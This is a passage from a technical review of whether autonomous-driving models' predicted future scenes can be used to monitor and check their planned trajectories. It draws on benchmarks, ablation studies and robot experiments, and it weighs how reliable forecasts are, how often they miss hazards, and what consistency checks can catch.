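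It's less clear that the imagined frames caused the improvement. In a separate test on recorded turns, the stronger planner had a collision rate of 0.39% without imagined frames, and the loop had the same rate when it ran all five rounds without the final selection step. Adding that step lowered the rate to 0.22%. So much of the gain may come from choosing among several proposals, and that choice is based only on direction, not danger.

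*SafeVL* uses an independent judge, a vision-language model that takes a video, writes structured reasoning and labels the situation safe or unsafe. The model is trained on recordings of safe driving and synthetic unsafe scenarios. It correctly classified 76% of videos on Nexar, a collection of real dashcam collisions that it had not trained on. This figure doesn't show how many of the errors were false alarms.

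*SafeVL* reduced collisions in NeuroNCAP by 8% when used to filter the trajectories of UniAD, an older driving model. Li and colleagues report that UniAD alone collides in 88.6% of these runs. The filtered version would still collide in roughly four out of five runs, whether the 8% is relative or in percentage points.

| System | Source of the future scene | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOREWARN | Separate world model | Separate vision-language model | A chosen plan, or acceptance or rejection of one |
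| VLA-World | The planner | The planner | A revised trajectory |
| ImagiDrive | Separate world model | The planner | A revised trajectory |
| *SafeVL* | None, since it judges the video it receives | Separate vision-language model | Safe or unsafe |

### Tests of the judges

A judge needs to understand how a scene will develop, and perceiving the scene accurately does not guarantee this. *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FutureVQA, a test of about 2,700 multiple-choice questions on driving videos. A model receives five seconds of video and answers questions about a moment up to 12 seconds later. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers repeated each question with the options in a different order and counted it as correct only if the model answered correctly every time.

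| Model | With the future frame visible | 1 s ahead, unseen | 4 s ahead, unseen | 12 s ahead, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1% | 61.9% | 49.5% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.1% | 59.1% | 41.1% | 31.6% |
| LLaVA-Video | 58.1% | 53.7% | 46.5% | 43.4% |

GPT-4o did better than LLaVA-Video when it could see the frame, but worse at predicting four or more seconds ahead. This supports FOREWARN's design, in which a world model makes the forecast and the language model only interprets it. The first column is more relevant to a describer, which does receive a frame. Even with the real frame, the best model in this table failed on almost a third of the questions.

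In *Thinking Ahead*, Gong, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether generated frames help. Their FSU-Bench has over 3,000 questions on 150 nuScenes scenes, covering topics such as lane changes, pedestrians' intentions and risky areas. Models receive three seconds of video and the car's past path. Of the 13 models tested without extra training, GPT-5 scored highest, with 48.7%.

Some scores may reflect stock answers. Five models scored exactly 14.43% on questions about relative position, which would be unlikely if they were analysing the scenes.

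The questions closest to a monitor's job are about what would happen if the car made a certain manoeuvre, such as turning left for three seconds. GPT-5 answered 20.8% of these correctly and the best model 24.4%. The scoring is strict, since an answer must match exactly even when several options are correct. After training on similar questions, a small Qwen model improved from 5.4% to 50.2%, but only on scenes from the same collection of recordings.

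Gong and colleagues then added future video and trajectories generated by two world models, Epona and DrivingWorld. This generally improved the answers, and DrivingWorld helped more. As a control, they supplied forecasts from the wrong scene, which made the answers worse, so the vision-language models were using the content of the forecasts. The results are good evidence that generated frames can carry information a describer can use, although the researchers present the gains as charts and don't measure alarms.

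These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better, but better vision may not be enough. *AutoDriDM* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak link between how well vision-language models perceive driving scenes and how well they make decisions about them.

### A description of the picture is not the planner's reason

Even a perfect description of the predicted frame doesn't explain why the planner chose its trajectory. Suppose the frame shows a cyclist near the kerb and the car is slowing down. The describer may write that the car is slowing for the cyclist. But the planner may be slowing because human drivers in its training data usually slowed on similar streets. If so, it might not slow for a cyclist on a faster road, and no one could tell this from the description.

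A text trace has the same weakness when it doesn't influence the trajectory, but researchers can edit it and measure what changes. Editing a separate describer's text cannot affect the plan, because the describer works outside the planner. Its description is still useful for rejecting a trajectory that leads towards a cyclist, since that plan is dangerous whatever the reason behind it, but it is much weaker evidence that an apparently safe plan was chosen for a sound reason.

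The vision-language model can also describe the picture wrongly, and longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained vision-language models on accident videos, with and without a step in which the model wrote how the accident could have been avoided. With this step, one Qwen model recognised more of the accidents (76%, up from 61%) but also reported accidents in more of the accident-free videos (67%, up from 51%).

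The models had become more cautious, but Oh and Lee found no meaningful change in which parts of the image the models attended to. Hiding the object that caused an accident changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant object. If a model like this described predicted frames, it could produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with the frame.

### Narrower questions reduce the errors

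Supporters of describers can reply that the problem is open-ended text, and that a monitor should query the model for facts it can check. Toledo, Elbaum and colleagues tested this approach on real camera images in *Monitoring Safety Properties for Autonomous Driving Systems with Vision-Language Models*. The models had to identify vehicles, people and bicycles, place each to the left, in front or to the right, and assign each to a distance band (within 25 m, 25 to 40 m, or 40 to 60 m). The table gives F1 scores for the resulting relations.

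| Task for the model | GPT-4 Turbo | LLaVA 1.5 | LLaVA 1.5 after training on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every relation in the image | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Answer yes/no questions about the image | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| List the relations of an object marked with a box | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Answer yes/no questions about a marked object | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.93 |

Narrower questions usually helped, and training helped even more. In *VLM-AutoDrive* (2026), training on dashcam videos similarly raised a general model's F1 for collisions from 0.00 to 0.69. However, the boxes in the test by Toledo and colleagues came from human-checked annotations, whereas a car would have to rely on an object detector.

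Toledo and colleagues then passed the relations to a logical monitor with three rules. One requires the car to brake if something has been within 25 m for two consecutive frames while the car was travelling at 25 mph or more. On 199 recorded drives, the monitor found 27 of 34 violations and raised four false alarms, a precision of 87% and a recall of 79%.

The monitor raised false alarms in four of the 27 safe cases (15%) in which the car was fast enough for the rule to apply. The rate across all 564 safe cases is much lower because in the rest the car was too slow for the describer's answer to make a difference. Some errors occurred near the limits of the distance bands. In one missed violation, a car was about 40 m away and the model placed it in the farther band.

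Gaining this accuracy means losing the describer's main advantage. The vocabulary has three kinds of object and six relations, with no traffic lights or road layout, so the monitor would not report the sliding ladder. A system could combine fixed relations with one open question about anything unusual, but the answer would be as error-prone as any other free description.

Predicted frames would probably be harder to read than these photographs. Li and colleagues report that generated frames often have soft edges and ghosting. Without boxes, the trained model's F1 on yes/no questions was 0.84 on the KITTI recordings and 0.64 on nuScenes. Toledo and colleagues attribute the lower score to blurred and dark images. With boxes, the F1 was 0.93 on both. The boxes in FutureSightDrive's frames might help a describer in the same way, but the planner draws them, so a pedestrian it misses gets no box.

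## Does the predicted scene determine the planned trajectory?

A monitor can use a driving model's predicted scene to judge its planned trajectory only if the two depend on each other. If the network computes the trajectory independently of the prediction, a predicted scene that looks safe is no evidence that the plan is sound.

Researchers have replaced text traces to test whether they determine the planned trajectory. Very few have replaced a predicted scene, which is why much of the evidence comes from robot arms.

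### Four designs

Let o stand for the camera images and other inputs, s for the predicted scene and a for the trajectory. A model can produce the scene and the trajectory in either order:

scene first: p(s | o) · p(a | o, s)

trajectory first: p(a | o) · p(s | o, a)

Here p(a | o, s) is the probability of a trajectory given the inputs and the predicted scene. By the rules of probability, both products can describe exactly the same combinations of scenes and trajectories. So even when forecasts and plans usually match, engineers can't tell which one shaped the other without knowing how the model works inside.

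FutureSightDrive and X-Mind predict the scene before they plan the trajectory. Their planners can use the prediction, but they also receive the camera images, so the trajectory may not depend on the predicted scene.

Bosch's UniDrive-WM plans a trajectory first, then generates a future camera frame from the present scene and that trajectory (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, *UniDrive-WM*, 2026). The frame therefore cannot be the reason for the plan, but it can show what the model predicts will happen if the car follows the trajectory. This works only if the frame changes with the trajectory, and a world model may instead continue the motion in past frames without relying on the action. *Does the Action Matter?* (2026) tests for this fault by changing the action and checking whether the forecast changes too.

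Other models generate the scene and the trajectory by removing noise from both at once, so each can influence the other. A conflict between them is a warning sign, but they may agree only because they share an error.

The remaining design uses prediction only in training. The driving model in *SV-WAM* (2026) normally runs without its video branch. Engineers can switch the branch back on for analysis, but the trajectory tokens cannot use information from it, so the predicted video does not affect the planned trajectory. The trajectories were identical with and without the branch, up to numerical precision. The video might still help show what the network detected, because both outputs start from the same encoded images.

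| Design | Example | What a monitor may infer from the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scene first | FutureSightDrive | A possible basis for the plan, if tests show that the planner uses it |
| Scene and trajectory together | ForgeDrive, in one of its modes | A conflict suggests a fault, but agreement proves little |
| Trajectory first | UniDrive-WM | The expected result of the plan, but not the reason for it |
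| Prediction only in training | SV-WAM | At most, what the network noticed |

Some models mix these designs. LCDrive alternates between proposed moves and forecasts, and VLA-World generates a frame from a first plan and then revises the plan. In both, a forecast can depend on one proposed move and influence the next.

The order in which a model predicts the scene and plans the trajectory can be a setting. In *ForgeDrive*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested one driving model in three orders on NAVSIM, a collection of recorded scenes. NAVSIM scores planned trajectories from 0 to 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and similar goals. The model scored 89.9 with the scene first, 90.0 with both together and 90.3 with the trajectory first. In the second stage of a harder test, the scores were 39.7, 41.2 and 42.3. In the trajectory-first order, which scored best,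 each frame comes too late to explain the movement it accompanies, although it can still influence the next step. A developer who optimises for driving scores may therefore make the forecast less useful as an explanation.

### Robot models that skip the forecast

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked in *Fast-WAM* whether robots need to predict the scene at run time. They built four versions of a model around the same pretrained video generator and tested them on RoboTwin, a set of more than 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots.

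| Version | Video prediction in training | Video prediction at run time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8% |
| Joint | Yes | Together with the movement | 90.6% |
| Scene first | Yes | Before the movement | 91.3% |
| No video training | No | No | 83.8% |

Leaving video prediction out of training lowered performance by eight percentage points, but leaving it out at run time did not lower performance. Fast-WAM needed 190 milliseconds per decision, less than a quarter of the time taken by models that predict video at run time. Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction may help mainly during training.

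This shows that a robot can work without a forecast, but a model that makes one may still use it. The test scenes also resembled the training scenes, since the training data included both the tidy and randomised versions.

*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues at Samsung, 2026) compared matched pairs of robot models that differed in whether the movement tokens could read the generated video. Access to the video lowered success by 2 to 4 percentage points on familiar tasks, but raised it by 15 to 16 points when the researchers changed conditions such as the camera angle, lighting and layout.

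### Disturbing the imagined future

Tang and colleagues also altered the forecasts inside trained models while leaving the current camera image unchanged. Mixing noise into the predicted frames, at up to half strength, changed the robot's movements by less than 1%. Swapping the order of the two predicted frames changed the movements by about 2% on familiar tasks and by 13% to 14% in unfamiliar conditions, where success fell by 24% to 32%.

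The forecasts therefore influence the robots' movements. However, a traffic monitor would mostly check the content of a forecast, such as whether a pedestrian is in the lane, and the robots tolerated damage to that content. This is weaker evidence against monitoring than it seems, because a half-noisy picture may still show roughly the same scene, and Tang and colleagues did not insert a clear picture of a different scene.

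The forecast's influence also varies during a task. In *Learning to Use Imagination*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 500 trials of five household tasks on a real robot, using a model based on the joint version of Fast-WAM. When they blocked the movement tokens from reading the forecast, a larger share of the failures occurred while the robot was searching for an object or approaching it. They then disturbed different parts of the forecast and found that searching and approaching depended more on the middle and distant parts, while grasping and placing depended more on the next few moments. The first result covers only shares of failures, so it does not show how much the forecast reduced failures overall.

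Latent tokens may have even less influence. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) describes a test of four vision-language models that reason with latent tokens about ordinary images. For every model and dataset, at least one uninformative replacement for the tokens, such as random noise, kept accuracy within two percentage points. That criterion is lenient, because other replacements may have lowered accuracy more. The result is still a reason to test LCDrive's tokens before building a monitor that treats them as the basis of the plan.

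### Recovering the movement from the forecast

A monitor can also check whether the forecast and the plan describe the same movement. Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Illusion*, developed such a check for robots, as part of a system called WISE. The robot's model proposes four candidates, each with a movement and an imagined video. A separate network, an inverse dynamics model, estimates from the video which movement would have produced it. For continuous controls, the score is

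L = average of |recovered movement − proposed movement| / σ

consistency = e^(−L)

where σ is the normal spread of each control in the training data. A perfect match scores 1, and an average difference of half a standard deviation scores 0.61. WISE averages this with the share of moments at which the two agree on whether the gripper is open or closed. It then adds separate scores for the smoothness of the movement and progress on the task, and carries out the candidate with the highest total.

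| Selection method | Success on RoboLab (50 episodes) |
|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 6% |
| Consistency alone | 16% |
| Task progress alone | 20% |
| All three scores | 24% |

On LIBERO, a larger set of robot tasks with 2,000 episodes per method, WISE raised success from 75.1% to 78.3%. Consistency seems to help, but on RoboLab, using consistency alone did worse than using task progress alone, and the full system beat task progress by only two episodes. WISE also made episodes take about 3.5 times as long. Ahmed and colleagues used the score to choose between candidates, not to raise alarms, so they report no recall or false-alarm rate.

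A similar check looks feasible for cars. Zhong and colleagues had ForgeDrive estimate the car's path from real future images, with an average error of 0.11 m. Estimating it from generated images would probably be harder. The check would also cover only the car's own motion, so a forecast that leaves out a pedestrian could still match the plan. If the model generates the scene from the trajectory, a match is expected and is little evidence about the plan. In any design, a match doesn't show that the forecast will come true.

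### Driving models that barely react to their images

If a planner ignores its camera images, it might ignore predicted ones too. Park and Shim (2026), in *Grounding Driving VLA via Inverse Kinematics*, argue that ordinary driving VLA models largely do ignore them. In most training examples, the car's speed and the route instruction are enough to predict the next few seconds. If ε is the share of examples in which the images matter, the training loss is

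loss = (1 − ε) · loss in routine driving + ε · loss when the images matter

When ε is small, routine examples dominate training. Any variation that the images cause in a routine trajectory counts as error, so training pushes the network to ignore the images. This doesn't prove that the best network ignores them, because a network that recognises the important cases could let the images change the trajectory only in those cases.

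Park and Shim address this problem by giving the trajectory decoder only the current and predicted visual states. A language model takes in the camera images, speed and instruction and predicts the next visual state as a set of vectors. Park and Shim call the decoding step inverse kinematics because the decoder works out the movement that connects a start state to an end state.

To test several models, they pasted a vehicle into the camera image close in front of the car and kept the other inputs fixed.

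| Model | Plans that slowed down | Average change in the three-second endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Impromptu-VLA | 38.8% | −0.00 m |
| OpenDriveVLA | 44.2% | −0.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 54.5% | −0.12 m |
| Park and Shim's model | 63.8% | −1.04 m |

The three ordinary models hardly reacted. Park and Shim's model reacted more, but over a third of its plans still did not slow down for a vehicle right in front. The result may not apply to newer models. When Manalu and colleagues blanked the cameras of Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, its trajectory moved by more than 3 m.

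It is also unclear how much the predicted scene contributes. When Park and Shim replaced the restricted decoder with a simple one, average trajectory error rose from 0.06 m to 0.31 m. But when the language model reconstructed the current scene instead of predicting the next one, the error rose only to 0.07 m, mostly in turns and other dynamic driving.

That small difference is suspicious because a reconstruction of the present scene should not reveal the car's speed, yet the decoder still produced accurate trajectories. The language model receives the speed and the instruction, so it may pass them on inside the vectors that are supposed to represent the scene. If so, a monitor that decoded those vectors into a picture would miss part of what determines the plan. The 0.06 m error also needs independent replication, since the best competing model in the same comparison has an error of 0.30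 m.

### Replacing the forecast in a driving model

*ForeDrive* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a direct test in driving. Its planner uses the current camera image and latent tokens that predict the scene one, two, three and four seconds ahead. The researchers changed only the predicted tokens in a trained model and scored the new plans on 12,147 NAVSIM scenes.

| Predicted tokens given to the planner | Overall score | Time-to-collision score |
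|---|---|---|
| Computed from the real future images | 89.6 | 96.0 |
| The model's own forecast | 89.4 | 95.4 |
| Own forecast with the four moments shuffled | 89.4 | 95.4 |
| Own forecast with 75% of tokens removed | 89.0 | 95.7 |
| All zeros | 88.0 | 95.9 |
| The current scene repeated | 87.0 | 93.7 |
| A forecast from another scene | 87.0 | 93.2 |

The forecast clearly influences the plan, and a wrong forecast does more harm than no forecast. The car was more cautious and made less progress without a forecast, but it came closer to collisions when given the forecast from another scene. A monitor that detects wrong forecasts in this model could therefore be detecting a cause of bad plans.

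The influence is modest, however. The planner scored 88.9 when the researchers trained it on the current image alone and 84.2 when they trained it on the forecast alone. The replacement test also measures scores instead of how far the trajectory moves, so a trajectory could move by metres without changing its score. And using a forecast from another scene changes almost everything in the prediction at once, so the drop in score doesn't show whether the planner would respond to a single predicted pedestrian.

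*AR-WAM* (Luo, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) provides a driving counterpart to Fast-WAM. Toyota's AR-WAM also receives recent camera frames, which already show how other vehicles are moving.

| Forecast at run time | Ordinary scenes | Harder, altered scenes | Relative delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 37.3 | 0.8 |
| One quick pass | 91.5 | 38.6 | 1.0 |
| Clear video, ten passes | 91.5 | 38.8 | 4.2 |

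The two score columns use different versions of the NAVSIM score. The forecast made no difference on ordinary scenes and helped slightly on the harder ones. The middle row is a problem for a monitor because the quick pass aims at the average of all possible futures. If a pedestrian is equally likely to wait or to cross, that average may show neither outcome clearly. A readable video would take about 0.6 seconds instead of 0.15, and the planner doesn't normally use that forecast.

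### From robot arms to cars

Some of the robot findings also apply to cars. Whether information from a forecast can reach the trajectory tokens depends on the network's connections, which work the same way in a robot and a car. In both fields, models can do well on familiar scenes without a run-time forecast, and the forecast helps more in unfamiliar conditions. The benefit was much smaller for AR-WAM than for Samsung's robots, though the tests and scores differ.

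Other findings from robots may not transfer to cars. Reversing the order of the predicted frames caused many robot failures, but shuffling ForeDrive's forecast had no effect on its score. Fast-WAM benefited from prediction mainly during training, whereas training ForeDrive to predict added only 0.1 points, and letting its planner use the forecasts added another 0.6. Much of what changes in a robot's forecast also results from its own movement, while a car's forecast has to include people who move independently of the car. A check on the robot's movement therefore covers more of the possible failures than the same check on a car.

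### The scene-swap experiment

No published experiment appears to edit one object in a driving model's predicted scene, keep the camera images fixed and report how far the trajectory moves. Such an experiment could settle the question for a given model. Take a crossing, and vary the pedestrian separately in the camera images and in the forecast:

| Camera images | Predicted scene | If the plan follows the forecast | If the plan ignores the forecast |
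|---|---|---|---|
| Empty crossing | Empty crossing | Keeps speed | Keeps speed |
| Empty crossing | Pedestrian in lane | Slows down | Keeps speed |
| Pedestrian in lane | Empty crossing | Keeps speed | Slows down |
| Pedestrian in lane | Pedestrian in lane | Slows down | Slows down |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the explanations. They are rare in ordinary driving, which is why recordings alone cannot settle the matter.

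The researchers would first reinsert the original forecast, which should leave the trajectory unchanged. They would also need a harmless edit of similar size, such as a pedestrian walking on the far pavement, because a planner might react to any unusual forecast. If D is the average distance between two trajectories, the effect is

effect = average of [D(edited, original) − D(harmless edit, original)]

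This test adapts the method Manalu and colleagues used for text, where the harmless edit was a paraphrase. The direction of the change in trajectory also matters, because a car that speeds up towards a predicted pedestrian is not using the forecast sensibly. Making the same edit in the camera images, with the forecast fixed, would show how large the forecast's effect is compared with that of the images.

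X-Mind would be convenient to test, because a researcher could draw a rectangle in its overhead sketch and compress the sketch again. LCDrive's training targets come from the positions of road users, so a researcher could add a car to that list and compute new tokens. For models without an editable forecast, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) offers a related method. It shifts a model's internal vectors so that another vehicle's predicted position overlaps with the car's path, then checks whether the plan changes. This tests an internal estimate of traffic, which may differ from the scene a monitor reads.

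The researchers should report the results separately for each manoeuvre, because a planner might use its forecast when merging but not when following a lane. The robots similarly relied on different parts of their forecasts at different stages. Developers would also have to repeat the test after retraining the model or changing the order in which it generates the scene and the trajectory.

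## Does the predicted scene show the danger that is coming?

Even a forecast that shapes the plan helps a monitor only if it shows the danger. If the driving model misses a pedestrian in dark clothes at the kerb, its forecast will probably show an empty lane. The pedestrian will then be missing from the rule checker's table and from the scene a vision-language model describes. The latent tokens will contain no sign of the pedestrian either, but a detector that reads them has a slightly better chance of warning of the danger, because it may have learned that dark streets with parked cars often precede failures.

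The three monitors share this blind spot because each one reads the output of the network it is checking. (A text trace that doesn't match the scene causes the same problem.) The blind spot limits how many dangers they can catch:

recall ≈ share of dangers that the forecast shows × share of those that the monitor catches

If the forecast shows only half of the dangers, even a perfect monitor catches only about half, apart from alarms it raises for unrelated reasons. These monitors are most useful when the forecast shows a pedestrian and the planned trajectory still runs through her.

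### Hazards that a model detects but does not avoid

This case may be fairly common. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) pasted pedestrians and stationary cars into real driving recordings, at points the car would reach 0.5 to 2 seconds later. Each of the six driving models tested drove into the objects most of the time. The best result was Alpamayo 1.5's with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, where 62% of its plans were unsafe.

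Poor detection doesn't explain most of these failures. In the great majority of the pedestrian scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor, Alpamayo 2, wrote that the car should slow down or stop for the pedestrian, but the trajectories they generated didn't slow it enough. Another model, ReCogDrive, hardly reacted to the objects at first, and their presence made only 0.5% more of its plans safe. The figure rose to 41.4% after Theodoridis and colleagues retrained only the part that generates the trajectory, so the rest of the network had probably encoded the objects already.

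*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. Supplying the missing constraint directly to the trajectory generator reduced the rate at which the planned path overlapped the obstacle from 58.1% to 14.5%.

However, this evidence comes from text traces and internal representations, not from predicted scenes. One of the six models, DriveWAM, does generate future video as a basis for its trajectory. A pedestrian standing two seconds ahead made only about 2% more of its plans safe. The benchmark scores only trajectories, so it doesn't show whether the predicted video contained the pedestrian. A monitor could have caught many of these failures only if it did.

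### Collisions that generated video leaves out

The most direct test of whether predicted driving scenes show coming danger had discouraging results. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a test on 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes. Each world model received a single image from shortly before the crash, along with the path the car actually took, and generated the next 25 frames. The researchers then checked by hand whether the video showed a collision.

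| World model | Real crashes shown, starting 0.5 s before impact | False collisions in safe clips from the same dashcam collection | False collisions on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | 1% or less |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | 1% or less |
| New model, trained partly on crashes | 86% | 8% | 1% or less |

If GEM's forecasts started half a second before impact, a perfect rule checker would have caught about one crash in eight. The results for both Vista and GEM were even worse when the forecasts started earlier.

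The researchers attribute this to survivorship bias. Public driving datasets contain almost no crashes, because the human drivers who recorded them usually acted in time to prevent one. A model trained on these recordings learns to predict safe outcomes for dangerous situations.

The generated videos avoided the crashes in several ways. Most often, the car did not follow the path it was given. For example, it stopped before it reached a crossing van. In other videos, the two vehicles moved at the same speed, so the gap never closed, or the scene froze. Sometimes the other road user swerved or vanished. The inverse-dynamics check that Ahmed and colleagues built for robots might catch the most common error, because the car's movement in the video would not match the plan, but it would not catch a van that vanishes.

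The comparison probably overstates the new model's advantage, because that model trained on more than 6,000 other crash clips from the same collection. The recorded path also seems to continue past the impact, so a sudden jolt or stop could have revealed the crash. Vista and GEM received the same path but had few crashes in their training data from which to learn what such a jolt means. Their predictions also come from general world models, not from planners, but many planners train on the same crash-free datasets, and their forecasts may well have the same bias.

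Standard quality scores don't reveal the problem, because a video in which a van fades away can still consist of convincing frames. In a table in *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025), Vista's frames score better for realism than those of most other models from 2024.

### Road users that disappear or appear from nowhere

*What-If World* (2026), a benchmark for generated video, lists other errors in driving scenes, such as a taxi ahead turning into a bus or new lanes appearing where there was grass. An invented lane could cause a rule checker to accept an illegal manoeuvre, and an invented vehicle would cause a false alarm.

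Overhead forecasts may be less prone to this. *Extended Field of View Analysis for VideoGAN-based Trajectory Generation* (2026) reports that vehicles almost never appeared from nowhere, merged or split in its generated overhead scenes. In long scenes, however, some vehicles slowly vanished while waiting at red lights. The paper treats this as harmless for its purpose of generating realistic trajectories, but in a monitor's forecast the same error would remove a stationary car from the road ahead.

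Temporarily hidden road users are even harder to predict. *MemoBench* (2026) tested ten general video models on scenes in which an object disappears from view and then returns, and none reliably kept track of the object.

Driving benchmarks rarely penalise a model for forgetting a hidden road user, such as a cyclist behind a van. According to *BeyondSight* (2026), they usually count only the road users that the sensors can detect at that moment. Adding the hidden road users to nuScenes raised the number of labelled boxes from 932,000 to 1.33 million, an increase of about 43%. The paper gives the increase as 30%, which is actually the hidden road users' share of the new total.

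### How far ahead a forecast is reliable

Forecasts get worse the further ahead they go because each predicted moment builds on the one before. Zeng and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, list blur, drifting positions and disappearing objects among the typical results.

Forecasts of ordinary traffic can be quite good over two seconds. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) tested a world model on replayed traffic from NGSIM, a collection of recorded vehicle movements, and found a median error of 0.56 m for nearby vehicles after two seconds. The model flagged 93% of dangerous actions and 10% of safe ones. A much simpler forecast, in which every vehicle keeps its current speed and direction, would catch 85% of dangerous actions at the same false-alarm rate. The learned forecast helps, but much of the performance comes from simple physics. Because NGSIM supplies the vehicles'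 positions, the test doesn't cover failures to detect someone, which are the main cause of the shared blind spot.

Robot experiments give a rough idea of how suddenly reliability can collapse. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a robot that planned from its own predictions succeeded in over 90% of attempts at tasks close to its training when it went up to ten control steps without a new observation, but it failed at 25 steps. These steps don't translate directly into seconds of driving.

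### Accurate forecasts and safe driving

A forecast can have a low average error even if it badly misplaces a pedestrian. Suppose it places 999 road users 0.3 m from their true positions but shows one pedestrian still on the kerb, 3 m from where she will actually be. That mistake raises the average error only from 0.3 m to 0.303 m, although she may be the only road user whose position matters for safety.

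Most of these averages also come from open-loop tests, which compare each prediction with a recording and then return the car to its recorded position. In a closed-loop test, the car continues from wherever its own decisions have taken it. A small steering error can take the car to a position unlike those in the training data, where the model's next prediction is worse and causes a larger error. Zeng and Dong cite work in which models with similar open-loop errors had closed-loop success rates from 20% to 100%.

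They propose a measure of the difference, the Closed-loop Safety Gap (CSG):

CSG = open-loop accuracy − closed-loop safety

closed-loop safety = 1 − (collision rate / route complexity)

Open-loop accuracy is a score from 0 to 1. With an accuracy of 0.9, a collision rate of 0.3 and a route complexity of 1, closed-loop safety is 0.7, so the gap between accuracy and safety is 0.2. A large positive gap means that the model predicts well but doesn't drive safely.

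The formula doesn't specify how to measure route complexity. If the complexity in the example were 2, the gap would fall to 0.05 with the same collisions. A model that scores 0.5 on both parts has no gap, although it is neither accurate nor safe. A more basic problem for monitoring is that the CSG doesn't show whether the forecasts left out the hazards or the planner ignored them. A monitor that reads forecasts can help only if the planner ignored them. Counting how many real crashes appear in the forecasts, at several times before impact, is more useful.

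### Comparing the forecast with what happens next

Supporters of these monitors can reply that a car doesn't have to trust its forecast blindly. Like a prediction-error detector, a monitor can compare each forecast with the camera images that follow. The idea is not new. In *Acting upon Imagination* (2021), a robot can keep following its plan as long as the observed state s stays within the predicted range:

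μ − cσ ≤ s ≤ μ + cσ

Here μ is the predicted state, σ is the model's uncertainty and c sets how strict the check is.

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, tested whether this kind of agreement separates success from failure. They used two robot models that predict both movements and future images, Cosmos-Policy and LingBot-VA. The robot carried out the predicted movements in simulation, and the researchers compared the predicted observation ô with the real one o:

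consistency = e^(−0.1 · d(ô, o))

The distance d is the mean squared difference between the latent vectors of the two images. A perfect prediction scores 1. Because some tasks are harder to predict than others, the researchers compared each attempt only with other attempts at the same task.

Successful attempts generally had higher consistency. A simple classifier using only this score had an AUROC of 0.77 for Cosmos-Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA. But these figures cover only the tasks in which successes scored higher on average, so they overstate how well the check would work on a new task. The score also describes a whole attempt, so it is more useful for diagnosing a failure afterward than for warning of one early.

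In some tasks, such as turning on a tap, failures scored higher than successes. Often the robot had got stuck and almost nothing moved, so the next image was easy to predict. Ruan and colleagues call this background collapse. A car that has wrongly stopped in a live lane could also score well, while a safe drive through a busy junction could score poorly because so much is moving.

Ruan and colleagues also tried a version that needs no real observation. The model generates eight futures, and the robot follows the one closest to their average. This raised the success rate from 66.6% to 67.3% for Cosmos-Policy and from 90.2% to 93.0% for LingBot-VA. The method would be risky for spotting rare hazards, because if seven forecasts show an empty road and one shows a child running out, the one with the child is furthest from the average and would not be chosen.

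### A check while the plan is running

In *When to Trust Imagination*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a check that runs during the task. Their robot model predicts future images and 64 movements at a time. As the robot moves, a small network compares the latest camera image with the predicted images, the remaining movements and the instruction. It then estimates the probability that the rest of the plan will still work. If the probability falls below 0.5, the robot makes a new plan.

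On about 2,000 simulated attempts, the check was a useful but imperfect warning, with an AUROC of 0.786. When the robot carried on regardless, it failed in 77.8% of the attempts the check would have interrupted and 31.6% of those it would have allowed to continue.

Adding the check raised success on a real robot from 61.7% to 75.0%. In simulation with varied conditions, success rose only from 87.4% to 88.2%. Simpler checks that measured how similar the predicted and real images were did worse (about 85%) than no check. Wang and colleagues note that many visual differences are harmless, while a tiny change in the robot's grip can ruin the next movement. Each of their own checks took 0.015 seconds on a data-centre processor, which would be fast enough for a car.

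The same method could catch a forecast that diverges from the real scene. Suppose the forecast keeps the car ahead at a constant distance, as Vista's sometimes did, but the real gap is closing at 5 m/s. After half a second, the forecast is wrong by 2.5 m, which a monitor should be able to detect. The benefit may be smaller than for robots, though, because Alpamayo 1.5 already replans every tenth of a second, so it has less time to follow an outdated plan.

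An object that the model never detects is a harder problem. If the monitor compares latent vectors from the driving model's own image encoder, an undetected pedestrian may be missing from both the forecast and the new observation, so the two match. Comparing raw pixels could reveal the pedestrian, but someone far away may cover only a few pixels, and shadows and reflections also cause differences.

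Some hazards also appear too late for the monitor to prevent a collision. At 50 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s², about the limit on a dry road, needs 12 m to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to detect the mismatch, the car travels another 7 m before braking. It would hit a child who runs out from behind a van 15 m ahead, even though the monitor worked correctly.

### A second forecast with different blind spots

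A separate world model helps less the more often it misses the same hazards as the planner. Suppose each misses 10% of hazards. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 1% of hazards. But if the separate model missed half of the hazards that the planner missed, both would miss 5%. Two networks trained on the same crash-free recordings are likely to be closer to the second case.

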